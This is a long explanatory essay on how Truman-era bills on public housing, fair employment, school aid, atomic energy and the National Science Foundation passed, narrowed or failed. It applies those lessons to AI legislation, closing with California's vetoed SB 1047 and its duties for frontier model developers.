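Truman himself was responsible for part of the shortfall. After the Korean War began, he cut back home building of every kind to save materials and labor for defense. In fiscal 1952 the program fell 85,000 homes short of the act's figure. Truman's own request accounted for 60,000 of those homes, and Congress's limit for the other 25,000. Eisenhower, Truman's successor, asked only to keep the program at its existing rate.

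The 1950 elections had also reduced the Democrats' House seats from 263 to 235, according to ProQuest's *Eighty-Second Congress*. The housing program had survived by five votes, so the loss of 28 Democrats put it at risk.

The appropriations bill also let opponents target public housing alone. In 1949 a member who wanted slum clearance or farm loans had to accept public housing to get them. By 1951 those programs were already law, so members could vote to shrink public housing without giving up anything else. Truman could have vetoed the bill, but it also funded many other agencies, and he signed it.

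Opponents also needed less support to limit construction than to repeal the law. A repeal would have had to pass both houses and survive Truman's veto. To limit construction, they needed only a House majority willing to hold out in negotiations with the Senate over a bill that Congress had to pass every year. The result was a compromise well below the president's request.

### Opposition in the cities

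Even with full funding, the federal government could not build homes unless a local authority proposed them and the local government agreed. This rule helped supporters answer the charge of federal control, but it also let opponents lobby hundreds of local governments.

The builders' and lenders' associations mailed their members campaign kits with ready-made newspaper advertisements that read, "Can you afford to pay somebody else's rent?" In its 1950 kit, the savings and loan league advised members to play down the charge of socialism because it had not worked very well and an argument about taxes was easier to understand. *How Did Public Housing Survive the 1950s?* (2005) describes many local referendums in which voters across the country blocked construction.

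California voters approved Proposition 10, which required a local referendum before any new project. Los Angeles voters removed a mayor who supported public housing, and a planned program there survived for a time only because the courts upheld it. In Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia, white residents' opposition to Black neighbors was a major obstacle.

Public housing was also losing its appeal as an emergency measure. Private builders were starting more than a million homes a year by 1950, and the postwar shortage was easing. Von Hoffman argues that the program had never built a strong popular following, even among its tenants, so it had few defenders when local campaigns against it began.

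### Survival on a smaller scale

Eisenhower chose Albert Cole, a former Kansas congressman who had opposed public housing, to run the federal housing agency. One of Eisenhower's housing advisers later recalled that when Cole was told in his job interview that he might have to close the agency, he replied that he "understood perfectly."

Cole instead became a defender of the program. He later said Taft had made him promise to carry out the public housing law "fully in fact and in spirit." Taft died in July 1953 and could not defend the program for long, but having a Republican sponsor may have mattered more under a Republican president than it had in 1949.

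The Housing Act of 1954 authorized another 35,000 units but restricted which cities could have them. In the first 11 months of the fiscal year, the government signed contracts for just 142 units. Officials then interpreted the rules generously and, in the last week of June 1955, signed large contracts with places including New York City, Puerto Rico and Chicago. A month later the House voted 217 to 188 to remove public housing from that year's housing bill, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 84th Congress > House > Vote 72*. The final law kept the program.

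Slum clearance, the part of the 1949 package that business wanted, grew, while public housing, which business opposed, barely survived. The political scientist Richard Flanagan argues that the 1954 act created a new consensus that commercial redevelopment, rather than public housing, was the remedy for declining cities.

### How to count the Housing Act

Local authorities had completed only about 250,000 of the 810,000 homes by the end of the 1950s. They took roughly two decades to build all 810,000, which Congress had scheduled for six years. By comparison, federal mortgage insurance supported 844,535 single-family homes from 1955 to 1959.

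The Housing Act counts among Truman's legislative victories as a broad law that passed, but for the families it was supposed to house, it was closer to a small program that opponents cut further. Counting only enacted laws would miss this, just as it would miss the problem if Congress authorized a federal AI testing center and then gave it little money.

The 250,000 homes still mattered to their residents, and very few would have been built without the act, because public housing construction had almost stopped by the late 1940s. Supporters could also ask for a higher limit each year, which was much easier than passing a new housing law.

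## Fair employment and school aid: what narrowing a bill did

Liberals kept the Housing Act alive in 1949 by voting down a ban on segregation in public housing. Sponsors of a permanent Fair Employment Practices Commission (FEPC) had no such option, because banning discrimination was the whole point of their bill. Disputes over religion and race blocked federal aid to all school districts, but in 1950 Congress agreed to help districts near military bases and other federal installations, where those disputes mattered much less. Narrowing a bill worked only when sponsors could remove the disputed point and still keep the bill's purpose.

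### The fair employment bill

Roosevelt created the wartime FEPC by executive order in 1941, but it depended on Congress for money. The House voted it no money for fiscal 1946. The Senate, after a four-day filibuster, added $250,000, less than half the budget request. The final law kept the money but required the committee to close by June 30, 1946 unless Congress made it permanent. Congress did not, and the committee closed.

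The bill would have let a permanent commission investigate employers and go to court to enforce its decisions. In 1945 the House Rules Committee refused to release the bill. In the Senate, opponents filibustered for 18 days early in 1946, and supporters then lost a cloture vote. Republicans controlled the next Congress and had endorsed the idea in their 1944 platform, but their Senate leaders never brought a bill to the floor. After Democrats returned to power, Scott Lucas, the majority leader, announced in May 1949 that the administration would not seek a vote on any civil rights bill that session.

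The House finally debated the bill in February 1950. The Rules Committee had again refused to send it to the floor, so supporters planned to use the 21-day rule, which prompted the attempt to repeal the rule in January. The repeal failed, but Speaker Sam Rayburn, a Texas Democrat, thought the "atmosphere" was wrong for the bill and helped block supporters from using the rule. They fell back on Calendar Wednesday, an old procedure that lets committees call up their own bills on Wednesdays.

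Samuel McConnell, a Pennsylvania Republican, then proposed a substitute with no enforcement powers. It would create a five-member commission to study job discrimination and recommend ways to end it, according to JTA's *House Kills F.E.P.C. Bill* (1950). The House adopted the substitute by 222 votes to 178 at 3:20 in the morning, after 15 hours of debate and delay. According to Congressional Quarterly's *Chronology Of Legislation On Civil Rights*, 104 Republicans joined the Southern Democrats to pass it. If 22 of those Republicans had switched sides, it would have failed. The House then passed the weakened bill by 240 to 177.

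In the Senate, the administration stayed with its own bill, which still had enforcement powers. Opponents filibustered the motion to take it up, so the Senate never reached the bill itself. Attempts to end the filibuster failed on May 19 and July 12, 1950, according to the U.S. Senate list of cloture motions.

| Cloture vote on the FEPC | For and against | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans |
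|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1946 | 48–36 | 56 | 22–28 | 25–8 |
| May 1950 | 52–32 | 64 | 19–26 | 33–6 |
| July 1950 | 55–33 | 64 | 22–27 | 33–6 |

Lucas blamed the stricter cloture rule of 1949, which Republicans had sponsored. But supporters would have been four votes short each time even under the old rule, which would have required 56 votes in May and 59 in July. All three times, most Democrats who voted opposed cloture on a bill that a Democratic president wanted.

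### Why a voluntary commission satisfied neither side

The Senate never voted on the weakened bill, so we can't conclude that Southern senators blocked it. Congressional Quarterly reports that there was some hope the Senate would accept a voluntary commission. On May 25, six days after the first cloture vote, Truman rejected that idea and other compromises.

He had reasons. Civil rights advocates called the McConnell bill "meaningless and ineffective," since an employer who refused to hire Black workers could ignore its recommendations. They had already seen the wartime fair employment committee work without real enforcement powers. The 1941 coal inspection law was just as weak, and Congress later added penalties. But coal inspectors could point to a hazard that killed white miners in Illinois, and mine owners had no bloc of senators to filibuster every further step.

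Southern Democrats did not want the voluntary commission either. In the House, 118 Democrats voted for the substitute, but 134 voted against the bill that contained it. The votes are totaled by party, not by member, but most Southern Democrats presumably voted first to weaken the bill and then to defeat the weakened version. Civil rights was the one subject that united Southern members, and they judged even small measures by what might follow. In a 1942 speech against a bill to abolish the poll tax, a fee that several Southern states charged voters, Senator Theodore Bilbo of Mississippi warned that once Black Southerners had political power, "they will demand social rights, economic rights, and other rights."

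Like the blockers in the earlier reporting example, Bilbo feared what the bill would lead to, and he thought that was nearly certain to follow. Weakening the bill could not reassure someone who objected to its direction, and a bill weak enough to be harmless was of no use to its supporters. Sponsors of school aid or housing could offer Southern members money, but a fair employment bill contained nothing those members wanted.

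Truman's refusal is still open to criticism, because a voluntary commission might have done some good in the 14 years before Congress banned job discrimination by private employers in 1964. It is hard to say whether the commission would also have brought enforcement sooner, since opponents could have pointed to it as proof that the government was already dealing with the problem.

### What Truman did by executive order

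Truman could act without Congress where the government was the employer. On July 26, 1948, less than two weeks after Southern delegates walked out of the Democratic convention over civil rights, he issued two executive orders. One barred discrimination in federal employment and set up a Fair Employment Board to review complaints. The other directed the armed forces to break down segregation.

Congress would not have passed the second order as a law. Seven weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 67 to 7 to set aside an amendment to end segregation in the armed forces. Some civil rights groups had threatened a campaign of civil disobedience against the draft, which they dropped after Truman acted.

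Once the order was in force, its opponents were the ones who needed to pass a bill. In 1950 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to let draftees choose segregated units, but the full Senate removed the provision, 42 to 29. The House removed a similar one in 1951. Apparently, many members who would not vote to integrate the army would not vote to resegregate it either. In the bargaining model, Truman had moved policy into the gridlock interval, where Congress left it.

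The services had disbanded their last all-Black units by late 1954, but the order had not ended segregation in the National Guard, which still had segregated units in 21 states in 1955.

In December 1951 Truman added a committee to promote compliance with the antidiscrimination clauses in government contracts. This came closest to the purpose of the FEPC bill because it applied to private companies, though only to those that did business with the government. Eisenhower replaced both of Truman's employment bodies with new ones, but he could have ended their work, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order. Congress can also deny funding to a body that exists only by executive order, as it had done to the wartime FEPC.

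### What the failed civil rights bills led to

Jenkins and Peck (2013), in *Building Toward Major Policy Change*, argue that the failed civil rights bills of the 1940s helped prepare the way for the laws of the 1960s. Their study covers the five Congresses from 1941 to 1950, when the main fights were over the poll tax and fair employment. Neither house held a recorded vote on an anti-lynching bill during those ten years.

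The votes give this argument some support. The House passed bills against the poll tax in 1942, 1943, 1945, 1947 and 1949, each time by more than two to one, but the Senate never held a final vote on any of them. Supporters of fair employment legislation fell eight votes short of cloture in 1946 and would have fallen four short in 1950 under the same rule. Nearly all of that gain came from Republicans, whose votes Democrats would need again in 1964.

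Several proposals from Truman's civil rights message of February 1948 also returned:

- **A Commission on Civil Rights and a Civil Rights Division in the Justice Department:** Congress created both in 1957.
- **Protection against the poll tax:** Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1962, and the states ratified it in 1964. It covered federal elections.
- **A fair employment commission:** the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination by larger employers and created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The commission could at first only investigate and seek settlements, although workers could sue. It gained the power to sue employers in 1972.

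The failed bills do not fully explain this. Jenkins and Peck also describe how the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation, the growth of the civil rights movement and a shift in public opinion put pressure on Congress. The bills of the 1940s probably made it easier for members to respond, because Congress already had draft proposals and a record of where each party stood. The bills are less likely to have created the pressure.

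The Civil Rights Act of 1957 is also an exception to what happened in 1950, because a narrowed civil rights bill passed. Part III of the Eisenhower administration's bill would have let the attorney general sue to protect any civil right. The Senate struck that section 52 to 38, which left a bill mainly about voting. It then voted 51 to 42 to require jury trials in many cases against people who defied court orders under the law. This change favored white defendants in the South, where few Black citizens could serve on juries. The Senate passed the amended bill 72 to 18.

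Southern senators still opposed civil rights laws in 1957, but they avoided a general filibuster because they expected to lose it and feared that losing would bring a stronger bill or a weaker filibuster rule. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke for more than 24 hours, but no other senator joined him. In 1950 the alternative to a weak bill had been no bill, but in 1957 it might have been a strong one. Legislators who oppose a bill in principle have a reason to accept a narrow version only when they think they are about to lose.

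### School aid passes the Senate and stalls in the House

School aid had much better prospects. Taft, who had once opposed it, sponsored a bill to give the states $300 million. In March 1948 the Senate voted 53 to 21 to take it up (Voteview, *80th Congress > Senate > Vote 165*), and passed it soon afterwards. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Federal Aid to Education* (January 1949), the House would probably have passed it too if it had reached the floor before the summer adjournment. Truman supported school aid, Democrats had promised it, and many Republicans favored it.

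The Senate passed a nearly identical bill on May 5, 1949, by 58 to 15 (Voteview, *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 86*). It received one more vote than the housing bill had two weeks before. But no general aid bill reached the House floor in that Congress. By October, half a dozen were stuck in the House Education and Labor Committee, chaired by John Lesinski, a Michigan Democrat. The Harvard Crimson's *Barden Bill* (1949) blamed one bill for a "violent religious and political row."

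Graham Barden, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced that bill because he wanted to limit the money to public schools. Catholic leaders objected that Catholic parents would pay taxes for a program that excluded their children's schools. The dispute became national news in July, when Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York attacked Eleanor Roosevelt in a public letter for her views on school aid. John McCormack, the House majority leader and a Catholic, also opposed the bill.

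The Senate bill let each state decide whether church schools could share the money. That compromise failed in the House committee, where one side wanted a definite commitment to church schools and the other wanted to exclude them. Tom Steed, an Oklahoma Democrat, complained, "The chairman cannot preside over a riot." Time reported that members argued behind closed doors for 19 days without result.

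Any rule the committee chose on church schools would lose votes the bill needed. Many Catholic members were Northern Democrats who supported most of the Fair Deal but would not vote for a bill that left those schools out. Many Protestant members, including Southerners whose states badly needed the money, would not vote for one that included them. A larger appropriation could not settle the disagreement, which was about who should get the money.

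Segregation divided supporters in a similar way. Southern members would oppose a bill that withheld money from segregated schools, but without that condition, civil rights supporters would be voting to pay for segregation. Congress had faced the same choice over school lunches in 1946. The House voted 259 to 109 to deny lunch money to states or schools that discriminated, but the final law only required states with separate schools to divide the money fairly between them. Religion was the main obstacle to school aid in 1949, but segregation became more of an obstacle after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1954. In 1956 the House added a desegregation amendment to a school construction bill and then defeated the bill.

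### Aid for districts with federal installations

While general aid was stalled, both houses agreed on a much smaller program. A military base or a weapons plant could bring hundreds of children to a school district, but the district could not tax federal land to pay for their education. According to *Impact Aid, Public Laws 815 and 874*, a House committee concluded that more than 1.8 million children in such areas would not get normal schooling without federal help.

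Federal Education Policy History's *Impact Aid, 1950* traces the idea to the Lanham Act, a 1940 law on defense housing that Congress extended to schools in 1941. In September 1950 Congress replaced these wartime measures with Public Law 815, which paid for school buildings, and Public Law 874, which helped with running costs. The amount of aid depended on how closely a child was connected with federal property.

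| Child's connection | Running costs (Public Law 874) | Construction (Public Law 815) |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on federal property with a parent who works on it | Full local rate | Up to 95% of average cost |
| Lives on federal property, or has a parent who works on it | Half the local rate | Up to 70% |
| Attends because of other federal activity | Costs the district cannot meet from other sources | Up to 45% |

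The "local rate" was what comparable districts in the state spent per pupil from local revenue. If that rate was $100, a district with 200 children in the first row and 300 in the second would get $20,000 for the first group and $15,000 for the second. To qualify, a district generally needed at least ten such children, making up at least 3% of its pupils.

Public Law 874 avoided the religious dispute because it paid local school boards for a specific loss, the local taxes that a military base took away. Church schools had never received those taxes, so they had a weak claim to compensation. Congress also barred federal officials from controlling any school's staff, curriculum or teaching, and limited the program to four years.

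The school aid laws left segregation alone. Districts that received construction money had to admit the children of federal workers on the same terms as other children, but "in accordance with the laws of the State," which in the South meant segregated schools. Soldiers' children could therefore be sent to segregated schools built with federal money even as the army was beginning to integrate its units. As with Hill–Burton hospitals, the program passed partly because it did nothing about race.

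### From military bases to poor children

The four-year program proved very hard to end. In 1958 Congress made the aid permanent for children whose parents both lived and worked on federal property, and extended the rest to 1961 (*Public Law 85-620*). About 4,200 school districts were receiving money under the two laws by July 1964, according to testimony in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Broadening School Assistance in Federally Affected Areas* (1964). A vote against renewal would therefore have hurt schools in many members' own constituencies.

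Experience with the program also weakened the argument that federal money would bring federal control. In a 1961 debate printed in the Congressional Record, Edmund Muskie of Maine said he knew of no unwelcome control in his state's many participating districts. Lee Metcalf of Montana, who had led House hearings on renewing the laws, agreed. Both men supported the program, but its opponents had had 11 years to find an example of such control.

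The program also outlasted later attempts to shrink it. The Reagan administration tried to keep only the parts for federal property, military families and Indian lands, according to *Impact Aid’s 60 Years*, a history by NAFIS, the association of districts that receive the money. About 1,100 districts, with nearly 8 million students in total, still benefit, according to NAFIS's *Impact Aid History*.

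In 1964 Representative John Dent of Pennsylvania and Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon proposed extending Public Law 874 to poor children, so that districts would also receive payments for children on welfare and some children of unemployed parents. Samuel Brownell, Detroit's school superintendent, argued that if the government already paid for these children's food and shelter, it was as responsible for their schooling as it was for that of children on a military base. Dent told the hearing that the bill was not general aid but followed the "exact principle" of the 1950 laws.

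This was a large stretch, because a base takes land off the local tax roll, but the federal government had not caused most poverty as directly. Francis Keppel, the commissioner of education, liked the aim but warned that welfare rolls changed every month and that parents might not tell a school truthfully whether they were on welfare. The administration asked for more time to study the bill.

The next year, U.S. Congress' *Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965* (1965) used the same statute with a simpler count, adding its main program to Public Law 874 as a new title. A district's basic grant was half the state's average spending per pupil, multiplied by the number of school-age children in families with incomes below $2,000, plus some children in families on welfare. If a state spent $400 per pupil, a district with 1,000 such children could get $200,000. A district usually qualified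 if it had 100 poor children, or fewer if they made up 3% of its school-age population. The grants reached far more of the country than the 1950 laws did, but they were for programs to help disadvantaged pupils, so they were not quite the general aid that Taft and Truman had wanted.

The 1965 act also addressed each dispute that had stopped general aid. Public agencies kept control of the money and owned whatever it bought, but they had to offer services such as shared classes and educational television to disadvantaged children in private schools. Catholic children could therefore benefit without a grant to a Catholic school. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 already banned segregation in federally funded schools, so supporters of school aid no longer needed to add their own ban.

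The House passed the act by 263 votes to 153, and the Senate by 73 to 18. House Republicans voted against it by 96 to 35. Broad school aid passed the House mainly on the votes of the large Democratic majority elected in 1964, even though the old disputes were mostly settled and there was a 15-year-old program to build on.

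## Atomic energy and the National Science Foundation: broad laws that passed

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that only small bills passed under Truman. The same Congress that had cut the Full Employment Bill down to an annual report took ten months to put an entire technology under government ownership. By comparison, Congress took 17 years to enact a broad school aid program after the Senate voted for school aid in 1948. The National Science Foundation took almost five years, even though it was a much more modest proposal than the Atomic Energy Act and hardly anyone opposed its aims.

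### What the Atomic Energy Act did

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) created an Atomic Energy Commission and gave it a monopoly on fissionable material, mainly the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. Nobody else could own a plant for producing it, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, even if a private researcher had made it lawfully, though the government had to pay compensation. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a license to transfer or export the ore. The commission could also require reports on the ore, a minor clause in a law that, unlike the Employment Act, was not centered on reporting.

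The act also defined almost all information about atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material as "restricted data." It was secret as soon as it existed, whoever discovered it, unless the commission declassified it. Breaking the rules could be a serious crime.

A new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had sole charge of atomic bills in both houses and could send them to the floor. By contrast, the joint committee Congress had created six months earlier under the Employment Act could only study the president's economic report. The atomic committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress and lasted until 1977.

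Congress knew it was legislating early. In the act, it described atomic energy as a field "in which unknown factors are involved" and predicted that any law on it would need revision. The first commissioners' terms all ended after two years.

### The May–Johnson bill and the scientists

The first bill came from the War Department, where two lawyers drafted it from a 1944 proposal by Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They modeled it on the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the bomb. Commissioners would serve part-time for indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. An administrator and a deputy would run the organization from day to day, and both could be serving military officers. People who broke the secrecy rules could go to prison for up to ten years.

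Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, both Democrats, introduced the bill on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many of the scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found it unacceptable because they feared that military officers would dominate the part-time commissioners and that the secrecy rules would stifle research.

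In November, scientists formed a federation to campaign for civilian control, according to the Nuclear Museum. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Scientists' letters flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, which began to rewrite the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed it, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

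The scientists had never lobbied before, but they had unusual advantages. Few members of Congress understood the subject, neither party had a settled position on it, and the public was in awe of the people who had built the bomb. Most of the scientists accepted government ownership of the dangerous materials. They objected to the Army's role and the secrecy, so Congress could satisfy many of them without giving up control.

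### The McMahon bill

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. AIP's list of its 11 members includes the Southern conservatives Richard Russell and Harry Byrd. On December 20, 1945, McMahon introduced a bill to create a commission of five full-time civilians, who would have custody of atomic weapons. Groves objected to civilian custody, thought the security provisions were weak, and argued that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

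In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) supported a civilian commission and exclusive government ownership of fissionable material. He thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own the material. He also thought private companies should be free to develop devices that used atomic energy, and that patent owners should have to license those devices for a reasonable royalty.

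McMahon presented the choice as civilian against military control. This was a little unfair, because the May–Johnson bill also provided for a mostly civilian commission, but it made the question simple for the public. According to TIME, the committee's members agreed after five months that the country should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted there was none. The senators disagreed about who should guard the secret.

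While the committee was debating the bill, a spy scandal made Congress more cautious. On February 16, 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, had defected, and the Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, where Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had been giving the Soviets information about the bomb project. The committee renamed the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and added the rule on restricted data.

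The scandal also helped Vandenberg, who wanted a larger role for the armed forces. His first amendment would have let a military board review anything it thought relevant to national defense. After another round of protests, he narrowed it to military applications of atomic energy. The final version worked in four steps:

1. The commission had to keep a Military Liaison Committee fully informed about military applications and consult it on them.
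2. If the committee objected to something the commission did or failed to do, it could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy.
3. Either secretary could take it to the president.
4. The president's decision was final.

The armed forces therefore got information and a right of appeal, but no vote on the commission and no veto. This satisfied Vandenberg, and on June 1, 1946, the Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote or any objection.

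### The fight in the House

The House passed the bill on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, after almost five days of debate. Stars and Stripes (1946) said the fight had been much harder than the margin suggested. Members had changed the bill in several ways, so the two houses had to settle the differences in conference.

| Issue | Senate bill | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Five civilians | One or two members from the armed forces | Five civilians |
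| Director of military application | Civilian or officer | Officer | Officer |
| Maximum penalty for secrecy crimes | 20 years in prison | Death | Death, if the offender meant to injure the country and the jury recommended it |
| Sharing industrial uses with other countries | Allowed | Removed | Barred until Congress declared that international safeguards were in place |
| Patents on bombs and on producing their material | Banned | Allowed, with no secrecy rules | Banned |

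The House gave up its demand for military seats on the commission, as Time reported, but got much of what it wanted on penalties and foreign sharing. The vote to remove the sharing provision was 99 to 94, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946). Few members foresaw the harm that change would do. Roosevelt had promised to share atomic information with Britain after the war, but the Senate had never seen the agreement. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the Senate had seen it. Britain built its own bomb, and Congress did not fully reopen cooperation until 1958.

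Patents caused the most bitter dispute. A patent application must describe an invention well enough for an expert to copy it, so a patent on a bomb component would have made its design public. In *Patents and Atomic Energy*, Newman and Miller found it odd that the House would allow the death penalty for leaking secrets but would not limit patents to protect the same secrets. Newman had been the Senate committee's lawyer and was hardly neutral, but the House did take both positions. The wartime government had been just as attached to patents. A Navy patent adviser told the committee that the government had filed applications on the bomb so that nobody else could file first.

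The conference committee adopted the Senate's patent section. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, which criticizes the outcome, describes a 90-minute speech for the Senate version by Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican. He argued that it would protect secrets and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop. The final act revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material and compensated their owners. If an invention, such as a vacuum pump, also had other uses, its owner kept the patent for those uses.

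Both houses approved the compromise on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

### Why it passed, and how AI compares

Comparisons between atomic energy and AI are common. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Senator John Hickenlooper wants to consider a Senate select committee on AI, which would resemble McMahon's special committee. Four conditions helped the 1946 act pass, but they hold only in part for AI.

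Everyone in Congress accepted that atomic weapons were dangerous, because two bombs had just destroyed two cities. There has been no comparable event with AI, and members who worry about AI disagree about whether the main danger is misuse, loss of control or a Chinese lead. A disaster could change this, but it might not produce the law that safety advocates want. The spy scandal of 1946 made the atomic bill stricter about secrecy but did little for safety. If a foreign government stole an American company's most capable model, Congress might likewise require better security without addressing testing.

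The government also had no established private industry to displace. Companies such as DuPont had run atomic plants, but only as contractors, with no commercial product to lose. When businesses later became interested in nuclear power, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors under license, and in 1957 it limited their liability for accidents. The absence of an established industry is the condition AI most clearly fails to meet, because private companies already own the leading models and sell access to them. A federal takeover would therefore be extremely expensive, and even licensing would meet organized opposition that the 1946 bill never faced.

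In the bargaining model, members could accept a very broad atomic energy bill because existing policy was so far from what most of them wanted. The government already owned the plants and laboratories, which were spread across 13 states. Groves's policy, as the Department of Energy describes it, was to "hold the line" until a largely civilian commission could take over. Without a law, the Army would have kept running the project under temporary wartime arrangements, which hardly anyone wanted to make permanent. If Congress does nothing about AI, companies will keep developing it under whatever state laws apply. Many opponents of federal regulation can accept that, so they have much less reason to compromise.

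The last condition was that Congress almost entirely agreed that the government should control atomic energy and disagreed about who should be in charge. Such a dispute is easier to settle because each side can get some of the posts or a right of appeal, as the military did. In AI policy, whether the government should have control is still an open question. However, the argument over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI companies resembles the one in 1946 and gives both sides something to trade.

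These conditions are hard to rank from one law. The history of the National Science Foundation helps a little, because its main dispute was also about who should be in charge, but the other conditions were different.

### Two designs for a science foundation

In July 1945 Bush sent Truman *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which proposed a federal agency to pay for research and train scientists. Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, had been working on a rival plan since 1942.

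| | Kilgore | Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A director chosen by the president | A part-time board that chose its own director |
| Research | Basic and applied, including social science | Mostly basic research in natural science, medicine and defense |
| Distribution of money | Partly by region | By scientific merit |
| Patents from funded research | Usually the government's | Usually left to the researchers' institutions |

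Bush told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people," by which he meant Congress, according to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*. He also thought it should follow normal executive procedures, apart from a few rules that might get in the way of funding research. His critics, however, thought he wanted to free scientists from political control.

In July 1946 the Senate passed a compromise closer to Kilgore's plan, but it died in a House committee. The Republican Congress elected that November preferred Bush's approach. In May 1947 the Senate passed a new bill, S. 526, by 79 votes to 8, and the House passed its own version soon afterwards.

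### Truman's veto and the 1950 act

S. 526 put 24 part-time members in charge of the foundation. They had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Truman (1947) objected that two layers of part-time boards would stand between the president and the person running the agency. The director would also chair a committee to coordinate research across the government, including in departments that did answer to the president.

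Most members of the foundation would probably have worked for universities and other institutions that could apply for its grants. Truman thought this would create suspicions of favoritism even if everyone behaved honestly. He wrote that the bill implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes." The May–Johnson bill had a similar structure, with part-time commissioners whom the president could not easily remove. Bush had helped design both bills.

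Despite the lopsided Senate vote, Congress had no chance to override the veto. It had already adjourned, so the bill died without Truman's signature, in what is known as a pocket veto.

Truman could also wait, because other agencies were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research and development, and the bill gave the foundation no new money, only the right to receive transfers from those agencies. He therefore saw "no immediate gains" that would justify accepting the bill's faults. This was not true of atomic energy in 1946, which is probably the main reason the dispute over control lasted so much longer for the foundation.

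The Senate passed a revised bill in 1948, but the House did not vote on it. The Senate passed another in March 1949, which stalled in the House Rules Committee. Supporters used the 21-day rule to bring it to the floor, and the House approved it on March 1, 1950, by 247 votes to 126, according to the National Science Foundation. House members had added new security requirements, which many scientists disliked. Physics Today's *National Science Foundation* (1950) called them "crippling" and reported that the conference committee removed them.

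Truman signed the act on May 10, 1950. The president would now appoint the director as well as the 24 members of the board, with the Senate's consent. The board stayed part-time and kept a large say in policy and grants, so scientists still had considerable influence. Truman (1950) said that there had "never been any significant disagreement" about the objective, only about the means.

The resulting foundation was much smaller than Bush had planned. He had proposed a budget of $33.5 million in the first year, rising to $122.5 million in the fifth. The act limited appropriations to $500,000 in the first year and $15 million in each later year, about an eighth of his fifth-year figure. The first budget was $225,000. Congress removed the cap in 1953.

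During the delay, other agencies had also taken on much of the foundation's intended work. The medical research institutes had grown quickly, and by fiscal 1950 their budget was more than three times the foundation's annual cap. The Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission were funding a great deal of university science. These agencies all had their own supporters in Congress and little reason to hand over their programs.

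A Democratic Congress could have the same dispute with Trump in 2027. If it wrote a bill for a federal AI research or testing agency, many of its members would probably want to protect the agency's director from the White House, and Trump would have the same reason to object as Truman did in 1947. The bill could fail even if both parties wanted the research, particularly if existing agencies were already doing enough of it that waiting was tolerable.

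## California and New York: from a vetoed AI bill to disclosure laws

Truman vetoed a science foundation bill in 1947 and signed a revised one three years later. California did the same with an AI bill in one year. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to take reasonable care that their largest AI models did not cause a disaster. On September 29, 2025, he signed Senate Bill 53, which mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, signed an AI bill that legislators had agreed to rewrite along the lines of California's law.

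### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as heavily modified versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm," which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes that a model carried out with little human supervision. The term also covered other harms of similar severity.

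A developer's duties would have followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards.
3. Do not release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. Each year from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit report.
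5. Report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to verify the identities of their biggest customers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

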